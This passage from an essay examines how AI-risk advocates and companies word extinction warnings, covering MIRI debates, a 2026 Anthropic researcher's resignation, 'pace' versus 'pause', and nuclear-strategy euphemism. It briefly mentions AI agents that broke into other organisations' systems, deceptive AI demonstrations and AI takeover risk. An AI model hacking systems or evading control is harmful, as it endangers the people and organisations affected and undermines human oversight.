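Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued to Soares that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. He said the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill surely would not have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, written around the extinction threat, rather than the same bill with harsher terms. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on the public conversation, though he added that hindsight might have influenced this memory.

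If he remembered correctly, his measure of success was how politicians talked about AI afterwards, so the veto didn't test his advice. Cruz and Vance are relevant to that measure, but they may have disliked regulation for reasons no bill's wording would have changed. Shlegeris also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the danger of an AI takeover, and a drafter could reasonably have preferred a modest law to better political discussion of AI.

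The drafter later helped Soares judge which endorsements would impress people in Washington, and said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" his or her own picture of the Overton window. But the drafter still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because success in 2025 does not show what would have worked in 2023. A commenter who had helped write a report on AI, mostly in 2023, agreed. The commenter said that people at the time had resisted including "extinction" and even "AGI", and that pushing too hard was counterproductive. By 2025, according to the commenter, whole government offices took AGI seriously.

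Shlegeris attributed this change almost entirely to more capable AI, which would mean the mild speakers of 2023 were right to wait. Soares thought blunt speakers had caused much of it, and noted that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. Both could be right, since a demonstration of a deceptive AI persuades people partly because somebody explains plainly what it might lead to.

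A former staff member at the campaign group PauseAI had tried the milder approach of recruiting people through other complaints about AI. The group expected these recruits to start worrying about extinction later, just as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral arguments. It persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with 80,000 members, to share its material, but there was "literally zero uptake". Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The former staff member now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything. This is only one group's experience, and the artists may have ignored PauseAI for other reasons, but it counts against the assumption that a more familiar worry always wins more support.

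### Speaking plainly about milder beliefs

Soares had advised people to share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. Shlegeris agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doubts it. He argued that listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and will find it harder to ask why the speaker believes the claim. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept. "AI is a huge deal", for instance, needs less persuasion than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares replied that he did not want anyone to condescend or feign certainty, and that his point was about what people say, not their tone.

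A more basic objection is that many people in the field don't believe the book's title, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". One commenter strongly agreed that speakers should show courage, but rejected the title's claim and offered a weaker one, that the danger is real and society should do more about it. Another put the chance of disaster nearer 25% and would not simply call for a stop, because a badly managed stop might make things worse. This commenter compared calling for a stop to the way Iranian leftists confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

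Even so, when someone pointed out that such people often wish AI development would stop but end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive, the same commenter admitted having sometimes done this. Nobody had planned to deceive anyone, but in explaining a complicated view, people had left out its most alarming part. The commenter now tries to say "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this" more consistently.

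Luke Muehlhauser worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Sacks had accused of funding "doomers". Yudkowsky suspected that people like him chose milder words for the sake of "polite company". Answering for himself in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser attributed the difference in wording to how confident anyone can be about poorly understood future technology. His own reasoning since 2010 had led him to think that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone would die or be severely disempowered, but he was more agnostic once he allowed for the opinions of other thoughtful people.

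So he had two honest answers to the same question, one much more frightening than the other. A speaker in his position could mislead people by giving only the calmer answer, and can avoid this by giving both. Muehlhauser wanted people who agreed with Yudkowsky to argue "loudly and repeatedly", because political will was the main thing lacking. But he thought most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the EU's code of practice, came from dozens of people working quietly for years.

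### Blunt words about people

Some readers wanted to be blunter than Soares. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that if insiders don't call the people who build advanced AI evil, nobody will believe that insiders fear for their children's lives. Another user was willing to say that most staff at big AI companies were contributing to "the worst atrocity in human history" and doing things that were "deontologically prohibited", meaning forbidden by moral duty whatever the consequences. Miller called this a euphemism for "evil".

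The user replied that a person who has done evil is not always an evil person. If that is right, the longer phrase makes a different claim and so isn't a euphemism. "Deontologically prohibited" is still a poor choice for an audience that hasn't studied ethics, but "atrocity" is a strong word.

Commenters in the thread soon drew comparisons to Adolf Eichmann, who organised transports to the Nazi death camps. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, called the comparisons abhorrent and said they did not make him want to talk to the people making them, though he remained willing to discuss AI risk with people who disagreed with him. Soares ruled that readers could discuss whether avoiding the word "evil" showed a lack of courage, but warned that arguing over whether AI company staff *are* evil was likely to derail the discussion. He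 had advised people to name the danger plainly and politely. Barak's reaction suggests that insulting listeners can end a conversation that an alarming forecast would not.

### A mild review and a mild company

After the book came out, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, published a short and fairly mild critical review. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, took MacAskill to be largely content with the way things were going. Shlegeris was shocked and pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of a misaligned AI taking over "enormously important". As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance at perhaps 5%, thought this far too high and considered the AI companies reckless. Bensinger, who reproduced their exchange, accepted the correction. He blamed his mistake partly on not knowing MacAskill's other work well enough, and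 partly on MacAskill playing down his worries in the review.

Shlegeris thought the text was clear enough. But Bensinger missed the key sentence despite having spent about 13 years at MIRI, because "enormously important" could describe almost any serious subject. A sentence such as "I think there is a 5% chance that AI takes over, and that is far too high" would have been just as moderate and harder to miss.

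In 2026 Bensinger complained more broadly about "caginess" and "soft-pedaling" among effective altruists, and above all at Anthropic. Scott Alexander replied that Amodei had been open about his estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that nobody outside the field knows what those words mean, and that Amodei had given the figure only when an interviewer asked. He thought critics should judge a company by its average statement, weighting each statement by how visible the company tries to make it, rather than by the most alarming quotation a specialist can find.

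Weighting publications by readership makes a large difference. Suppose a company publishes nine cheerful announcements that a million people each read, and one frank essay that 100,000 people read. The essay is a tenth of the company's publications but only about 1% of what people read.

Bensinger's most specific example was a statement to lawmakers in which Amodei called long-term risks "abstract and distant" and suggested approaching them through more imminent ones. Bensinger found this indefensible from someone who expects extremely powerful AI within a few years. Bensinger did not date the statement, so his criticism is fair only if Amodei already expected this when he spoke. If he did, "distant" was a euphemism, used with the lawmakers responsible for responding to the risks.

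Bensinger also quoted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Greenblatt thought that people skimming it might not realise that Amodei saw a substantial possibility of most humans being killed. He also wished Amodei would separate what a reasonable government ought to do from what he thought politically possible. Leahy and Alfour had made a similar request in 2023, but had accompanied it with an accusation of lying.

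Alexander defended people at Anthropic and Open Philanthropy mainly by arguing that they don't call the situation hopeless because "they genuinely believe something different from you". He also accused MIRI of undermining other people's attempts to make AI safer. Bensinger replied that he had never asked Anthropic to call the situation hopeless, and that a company could think it had a good chance of solving alignment and still put a prominent warning on its website.

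Bensinger did, however, apologise for some of his own wording. His original post had summarised his opponents' views in terms they would never have used, with his criticisms built in, and had lumped Amodei together with "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". After Shlegeris and others objected, he accepted that many of the foundation's staff held very reasonable views and that his phrasing had been "needlessly confusing and sloppy".

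## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026

Bensinger had complained about Anthropic's "soft-pedaling" from outside the company. On the evening of 8 September 2026, an Anthropic researcher made a similar complaint on X. Five days later, X showed 169 million views for his first post.

### What Coxon wrote

In seven posts, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher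 resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Coxon's third post was partly about wording. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI's potential* (2026) reproduces the passage. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he said, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he heard the same people "express fear privately".

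If Coxon was right, these executives have not deceived themselves. By his account, they speak mildly to reporters and plainly to colleagues, as the candour claim predicts for people with a lot to lose. But according to the candour claim, mild wording also helps people raise a subject, and Coxon described executives using it to avoid one. The passage gives no names or examples that would let readers check this.

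Amodei's published writing fits the description to some extent. Greenblatt had already made a similar complaint about *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January essay. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei criticized "doomerism" in January for using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He distanced himself from alarming language even as he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In June the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, called a later policy essay by Amodei "another soft-pedaling essay".

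Coxon's colleagues quickly backed him up. Hubinger, the head of alignment research who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

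Hubinger agreed with Coxon less closely than it appeared. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about 2030, whereas Hubinger's was about 2036. The Irish Times headline may have merged their claims, since it paired Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline.

On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared what the two men had written and concluded that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The day before the interview, Amodei had published a plan under which companies would keep improving capabilities, but more slowly.

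### Why Sharma's letter spread less

Seven months earlier Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had also resigned publicly. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons, but did not say what most of these crises were. In a footnote, he explained that some people call the situation a "poly-crisis" with a "meta-crisis" underneath, and referred readers to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". Gizmodo mocked the footnote.

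| Who resigned | Best-known words | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | "Gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

Judging by the figures, plain wording seems to work better. Sharma's readers could not tell what he feared or whether his employer had anything to do with it. Leike at least named a company and a fault. Coxon named two companies and said what they were doing, who might die and how soon.

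But Geoffrey Hinton had also been plain. He left Google in May 2023 in order to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He was far better known than Coxon and later won a Nobel prize. Lichtenberg, who makes this comparison, writes that his warning was a major event but not on Coxon's scale. So plain wording isn't enough by itself, and Coxon had several other advantages:

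- Readers had spent the summer hearing about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems.
- Serving colleagues confirmed what he wrote. After earlier resignations, according to paddo, the companies' staff had mostly kept quiet.
- In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.
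- Many Americans had turned against the industry for other reasons. Polls first found majorities opposed to new data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left.
- He had publicity ready. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post.

He may also have been lucky. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable the more they hear it, and so repeat it to others. A true warning can start a cascade as easily as a false one, and the trigger may be just a well-timed post. The newsletter Interconnects likewise said that a fairly ordinary resignation had come in a changed environment, and added that "fear sells".

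The comparison therefore can't show how much of Coxon's audience was due to his wording. It is better evidence about what people discussed afterwards. Sharma gave journalists little to report besides his reading list, which Gizmodo covered, while Coxon gave them a claim that his colleagues could confirm or deny.

### Alarm, and the missing remedy

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already preparing a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Cruz's remark somewhat supports Soares's argument that politicians would engage with the danger if people described it plainly, but the summer's incidents may also have influenced him.

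People who took the warning seriously disagreed about whom to blame. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, blamed the companies' leaders, who he said were doing nothing about it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described a trap in which everyone believes the danger is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because the lead would pass to whoever worries least. Coxon's own account of Anthropic is closer to The Next Web's description.

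Others complained that he had frightened people without telling them what to do. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) wrote that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon had suggested the temporary ban and urged researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions", but neither suggestion is much use to a reader who doesn't work in AI. The blog that reproduced his posts asked whether he would have done more good by raising his concerns inside Anthropic. Perhaps he would have, but Hubinger and Marks, who were already inside the company, made their statements in reply to his.

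Some critics attacked Coxon personally. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job", though Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and in AI research for three years. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes". Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, called him "the newest prophet of the AI apocalypse".

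When Amodei criticised religious language in January, he hoped to avoid attracting words like "prophet". Coxon's best-known posts contain nothing religious, and he told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" and talked about human extinction instead. Critics compared him to a prophet despite this dry wording, which suggests that they object to the forecast and will use religious vocabulary even when the forecaster does not.

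### A sales pitch or a distraction?

The sales-pitch charge is that AI companies and their staff talk about extinction to attract investors, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. Benthall noted that the subject was back in the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed in June for a listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion.

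Coxon answered that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares became theirs to keep, and he left two months short of that. Axios' *Scoop* also reports that he still held shares in OpenAI. Those shares gave him something to gain if talk of extinction raises the value of every AI company.

His answer therefore clears him of one motive, but it doesn't clear his former employer. Hubinger's statement is stronger evidence against the charge, because a company that wants to impress investors would hardly have its head of alignment research announce that it has no plan. Nolan pointed out that both companies would have to disclose their risks, perhaps including this one, to investors before selling shares. Such a disclosure mainly protects a company from lawsuits, so the company would have little reason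 to use it to boast.

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, raised a related suspicion, describing what looked like a coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. The timing of the Wall Street Journal's article shows that Coxon planned the announcement. As paddo replied, people who resign with a message usually plan the announcement, and planning does not explain Hubinger's agreement.

The distraction charge accepts that the speakers are sincere, but holds that they draw attention away from likelier harms. Benthall sets it out with a formula from ordinary risk analysis:

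Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of a harmful event, the exposure is the value of what it might damage, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. If the exposure is every human life from now until the sun burns out, the product of the three is enormous for almost any hazard. The argument then depends on the hazard, which people who warn about extinction usually describe only as "AI", a term that covers a spelling checker as well as a superintelligence. Benthall thinks the likelier exposures are much more mundane.

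His demand for a precise hazard is reasonable, and Coxon partly met it by writing about AI that improves itself and can "hack anything". But a mundane harm is not more important just because it is likelier, since the likelihood of each harm has to be multiplied by the exposure to it. Whether people who hear about extinction care less about other harms is a separate question, which researchers can test.

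### Newport's reading of it as a threat

The day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport described a more specific hazard in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An AI agent, he explained, is an ordinary program that repeats a few steps. It sends a language model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, and sends back the result to get the next suggestion. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport thought the dangerous ones were a small class with four additional features: hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few limits on what the program will carry out, and days of unsupervised operation.

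He wanted companies to stop developing that class of agent, and thought this would cost them almost no revenue. He was sure Hubinger's words should make people angry. As he put it, staff of an American company were saying they were building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't avoid setting off by accident, and had no interest in stopping.

This overstates what they wrote. Hubinger's figure was above 10%, which is far from "probably". Marks had explained why companies keep building, citing commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Newport also guessed that Hubinger was talking about the agents behind the summer's break-ins, but Hubinger's reply mentions superintelligence, and Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent.

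"Threatened" is the wrong word, because a threat expresses an intention to do harm, normally in order to get something. But Newport had noticed that the word "risk" leaves out who is creating the danger. If an engineer says that the bridge he is building has a 10% chance of collapsing, people will want to know why he hasn't stopped. "Reckless" would have made Newport's accusation without implying an intention to do harm.

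Newport ended by supporting Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, and suggested that Congress should act next. Hubinger's frankness pushed Newport, a sceptic, towards regulation without convincing him that AI could cause extinction. Newport was reacting to the companies' own description of their conduct.

### What the polls asked

Lichtenberg thought the Overton window had never been so open to talk of an AI apocalypse, and cited the senators and "over 100 million accounts on X". But X had counted views, and one account can view a post several times. Viewing a post also doesn't mean agreeing with it, and fewer than one in 200 of the 169 million views led to a like.

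His polls instead measured attitudes to data centres and electricity prices. Shortly before Coxon's posts, Reuters/Ipsos found that 64% of respondents did not think it "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and that 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having a data centre in their area. These results are a good reason to expect AI companies to face a hostile audience, but someone worried about a higher electricity bill may never have thought about extinction.

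The polls that Lieu's office and the Future of Life Institute had publicised asked about remedies, and found large majorities for an off switch and for a government power to block dangerous models. Arranging all these numbers by date would not show that alarm is rising, because voters can favour an off switch for a machine they consider safe, and the figure for blocking models covers only Republicans.

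In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and the typical answer was 5%. When it asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable, and the extra five points came from the change of question. If AI Impacts had asked the first question in 2022 and the second in September 2026, newspapers could have reported that experts' fear had doubled.

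A pollster would have to ask similar groups of people the same question before and after Coxon posted to find out whether he changed anyone's mind. Even then, it would be hard to attribute a change to him alone, because OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models on the day he resigned, and Amodei's plan to slow down came out four days later.

### "Stop", "pause", "slowdown" and "pace"

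Amodei (2026) borrowed the verb in the title *We Must Pace the Frontier* from the July staff letter. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means taking "adequate time" to make the models safe and having outside evaluators confirm this. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Studying them for clues to later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

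His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed at once to the first step, the only one that would not slow progress. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but no limit existed in September.

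In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Their approval is easier to understand given what each of the available words would have committed them to.

| Word | What a company that keeps its word must do | What remains open |
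|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the work, at least until it is safe to resume | Who decides that it is safe |
| Pause | Do none of the work for a time | Which work, and for how long |
| Slowdown | Work more slowly than it otherwise would | How much more slowly |
| Pace | Take "adequate time" over safety and let outsiders check | How much time is adequate |

A slowdown is especially hard to verify because nobody can observe how fast the company would otherwise have gone. If it doubles its models' abilities in a year, it can say it could have tripled them.

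"Pause" sounds firmer, but its meaning also depends on what the company pauses. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. She also reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this last point. He also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay.

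Amodei called the change to one model's pretraining schedule a delay, as did Axios in its headline (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A LessWrong post called it a pause (StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both words are accurate for that model's pretraining but not for Anthropic's research as a whole, which continued.

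That greatly affects how much time the world gains. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimated that if it kept to this throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would take about two weeks longer to automate AI research fully and about four weeks longer to automate nearly all office work. By these estimates, the "waiting period" would gain several times as much time as the six-week delay, though the term sounds much less dramatic than "pause".

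Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because he was measuring the delay's harm to Anthropic and Lifland its benefit to everyone else. A LessWrong commenter added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which neither figure includes.

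The November essay also proposed a law that would make all leading companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Within three months of Amodei's first essay, "pace" was therefore tied to a number that an inspector could check, as one would expect if a vague word helps people work towards a definite plan.

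Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products, so a definite joint plan can cause legal trouble. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and AI companies already face an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down. "We must pace the frontier" is safer to publish than "we will hold our next model until June if you hold yours", because the second is an offer to a competitor. Anthropic did not, however, need anyone else's agreement to delay its own model.

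The choice between pacing and pausing depends mostly on how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei hopes that a year or two would help greatly, and that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries then to negotiate a slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts his more hopeful view without arguing for it. He thought Amodei had to hold that view because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy.

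## The language of nuclear strategy

Nuclear strategists had to find words for a possible catastrophe, and for restraint in a race towards it, decades before Amodei settled on "pace". One outsider who learned their language described how learning it affected her.

### A year among the strategists

In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn joined 47 other college teachers, nine of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons. It was taught by "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and supply the theory behind American nuclear policy. Cohn found many of them charming and decent, and could not understand how they talked so calmly about nuclear war. She spent the next year at a university centre on defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, arguing with analysts and interviewing graduate students at different stages of their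 training. She published her account as *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987).

What struck her first was how bland the words were.

| Term | What strategists meant | What the term leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean bomb | A weapon that releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation | Blast also kills people |
| Countervalue attack | An attack on cities and industry | The people in the cities are part of the target |
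| Collateral damage | Harm to civilians and industry near a military target | How many civilians die |
| Surgically clean strike | An attack meant to destroy only weapons or command centres | Official estimates ran from 2 million to 50 million deaths |

These were technical terms as well as euphemisms. A 1976 study aid for US Air Force officers defines "collateral damage" as "unintentional but unavoidable", and it matters whether planners are aiming at civilians. But the distinction also lets a speaker sound more reassuring than the facts justify. As one of Cohn's analysts joked, "The Air Force doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories." General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities." The article, *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), adds that strikes on military targets would still have caused tens of millions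 of civilian casualties.

AI strategists have adopted some of these words. Arbital's old entry on pivotal acts allowed for "acceptable" collateral damage, and Bensinger called his less destructive pivotal act "surgical".

Cohn noticed that the analysts scorned President Reagan's euphemism for the MX missile, "the Peacekeeper", but used one of their own, "damage limitation weapon".

She believed that expert language excludes outsiders, so she tried asking well-informed questions in ordinary English. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, and she soon gave up. When she spoke of "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements" instead, they drew her into long discussions and taught her a great deal.

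But Cohn could no longer express her own concerns. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn, and the more she used the language, the less nuclear war frightened her. She also enjoyed the language, in which submarine-launched cruise missiles were "slick'ems" and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war was "kneecap". She thought people could discuss that aircraft seriously only because they could make fun of it. Critch's "ambiguous joking" about melting chip factories is similar, except that the strategists' jokes accompanied detailed plans.

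Her experience supports both claims about mild wording. Using the language let her join conversations she could not otherwise have had, but it kept her from seeing what they were about, much as Orwell had warned.

### Counting missiles

Cohn doubted that plainer words would fix the problem. She thought it would help only a little if an analyst had to replace "collateral damage could be limited" with a sentence about the "mass murder" of 10 million people. "Mass murder" is a loaded label here, and "would kill 10 million people" is plain enough. She was more troubled by what the strategists counted.

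She quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer on a world where each missile carries one warhead. Suppose both sides have 1,000 such missiles, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If one side fires everything, it destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 500. Krauthammer concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". Yet about a thousand nuclear weapons have exploded in the victim's country, and none in the aggressor's.

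If two countries each have 1,000 missiles with ten warheads apiece, one can destroy all of the other's missiles by firing 200 and still have 800 left. Strategists therefore worried that such missiles would tempt a frightened government to fire first. This arithmetic is useful for working out how to prevent a war, but when strategists use it to say that one side is "worse off", they are referring only to missiles. An analyst could describe every explosion vividly and still not include the deaths in the calculation.

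Cohn's article is one person's account of a year at one unnamed centre. She chose the examples and did not count how often people used each term. Her trial of plain English was short, and she was a newcomer and a woman in an almost entirely male profession. The men might have talked down to her for either reason, whatever words she used. To separate the effect of her language from these other causes, she would have needed a senior man to ask the same questions in the same plain words.

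Other newcomers told Cohn that they had stopped noticing the language and no longer thought it was the problem. She came to suspect that officials made their decisions for quite different reasons and used strategic theory to justify them afterwards. If so, better wording might expose a decision without changing it. She also cites interviews in which some strategists seemed to know that their models did not match the real world but kept using them because unnamed "other people" believed in them.

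The article is still influential. Musgrave, in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, calls it a "landmark" and teaches it in a course on nuclear weapons, and Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, describes how its ideas shaped her career. Their interest shows that readers find the article useful, but not that its findings have been replicated elsewhere.

### Herman Kahn and degrees of catastrophe

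The best-known defender of cold analysis was Herman Kahn, a physicist who advised the Defense Department and directed the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued that a nuclear war need not destroy everything if a country prepared for it. According to Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*, he upset the American public by "nonchalantly" mentioning casualties in the tens of millions. In his *Scientific American* review, James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, 2005) and doubted that Kahn existed. About five years after the book appeared, The New York Review of Books described Kahn's public image as that of Dr. Strangelove.

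These critics could hardly accuse Kahn of euphemism, because he named the outcome, tens of millions of dead, and then calmly compared it with worse ones. His calm was what offended people. According to the candour claim, plain speakers will be penalised, and Kahn did lose much of his reputation with the public. But he kept his access to government and was still writing reports for the Pentagon in 1972.

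Kahn replied with a second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). The Kirkus review quotes his warning that nuclear war could still happen, however "immoral, insane, hideous, or highly unlikely" it seemed. Most people pictured a "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything at once. Kahn thought other kinds of nuclear war were possible, and that people who refused to compare them could not prepare for the less terrible ones.

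Kahn made the argument most clearly in a later report, *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972). It cites an official estimate that certain wars of the mid-1970s might kill 120 million Americans. Missile defences and shelters costing $10–20 billion could reduce that to between 10 and 40 million, saving at least 80 million lives. The report says that even 10 million deaths would be "a major world catastrophe", but that the difference would be enormous. People who object that "doom" lumps extinction together with lesser disasters are making a similar point.

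In *Closed System*, a hostile review of the second book, Shuttleworth agreed that the outcome was a matter of degree. He joked that if everyone moved to the moon, people could fight a nuclear war on earth with very few casualties. Like Cohn, he raised a fair question about whether anyone could achieve in practice the reductions in casualties described on paper. A "limited nuclear war" stays limited only if leaders remain calm, know exactly what has hit them and can still reach their own forces. Arms Control Wonk (2009) makes much the same criticism of Kahn's "escalation ladder", a scale of conflict with 44 rungs. Strategists rightly wanted to compare degrees of catastrophe, but they often could not tell which degree they were discussing, because official estimates for a "surgically clean" strike differed by a factor of 25.

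The 1972 report also counts against Cohn's claim that the language did not allow certain questions. It objects that under American policy, "millions of innocent civilians" would be intentionally "exterminated" if deterrence failed. So professional strategists could raise a moral question in plain words in a report for the Pentagon. But they raised it to argue for missile defence, and someone who wanted to abolish the weapons might have been less well received.

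### "Arms control" instead of "disarmament"

By the early 1960s many officials could not comfortably support "disarmament". McGeorge Bundy, the White House national security adviser, wrote in 1964 that "unilateral disarmament" was "a tainted term". Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin offered an alternative in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. It rested on three interests that enemies share:

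- avoiding a war that neither side wants
- reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition
- limiting the scope and violence of a war if one happens.

Disarmament means having fewer weapons, but arms control does not have to. *The Future of Arms Control* stated that the level of armament might not fall. For example, two governments that each fear a surprise attack might agree on measures that reassure them both while they keep all their missiles. On this view, a missile that can destroy a city but not other missiles even has an advantage, because it gives neither side a reason to fire first.

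Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, explained that the armed services might eventually support measures against surprise attack because these were compatible with a national military policy. The contributors to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) were a mixed group that included Kahn, Henry Kissinger, the hydrogen bomb physicist Edward Teller, and Kenneth Boulding, an economist active in the peace movement.

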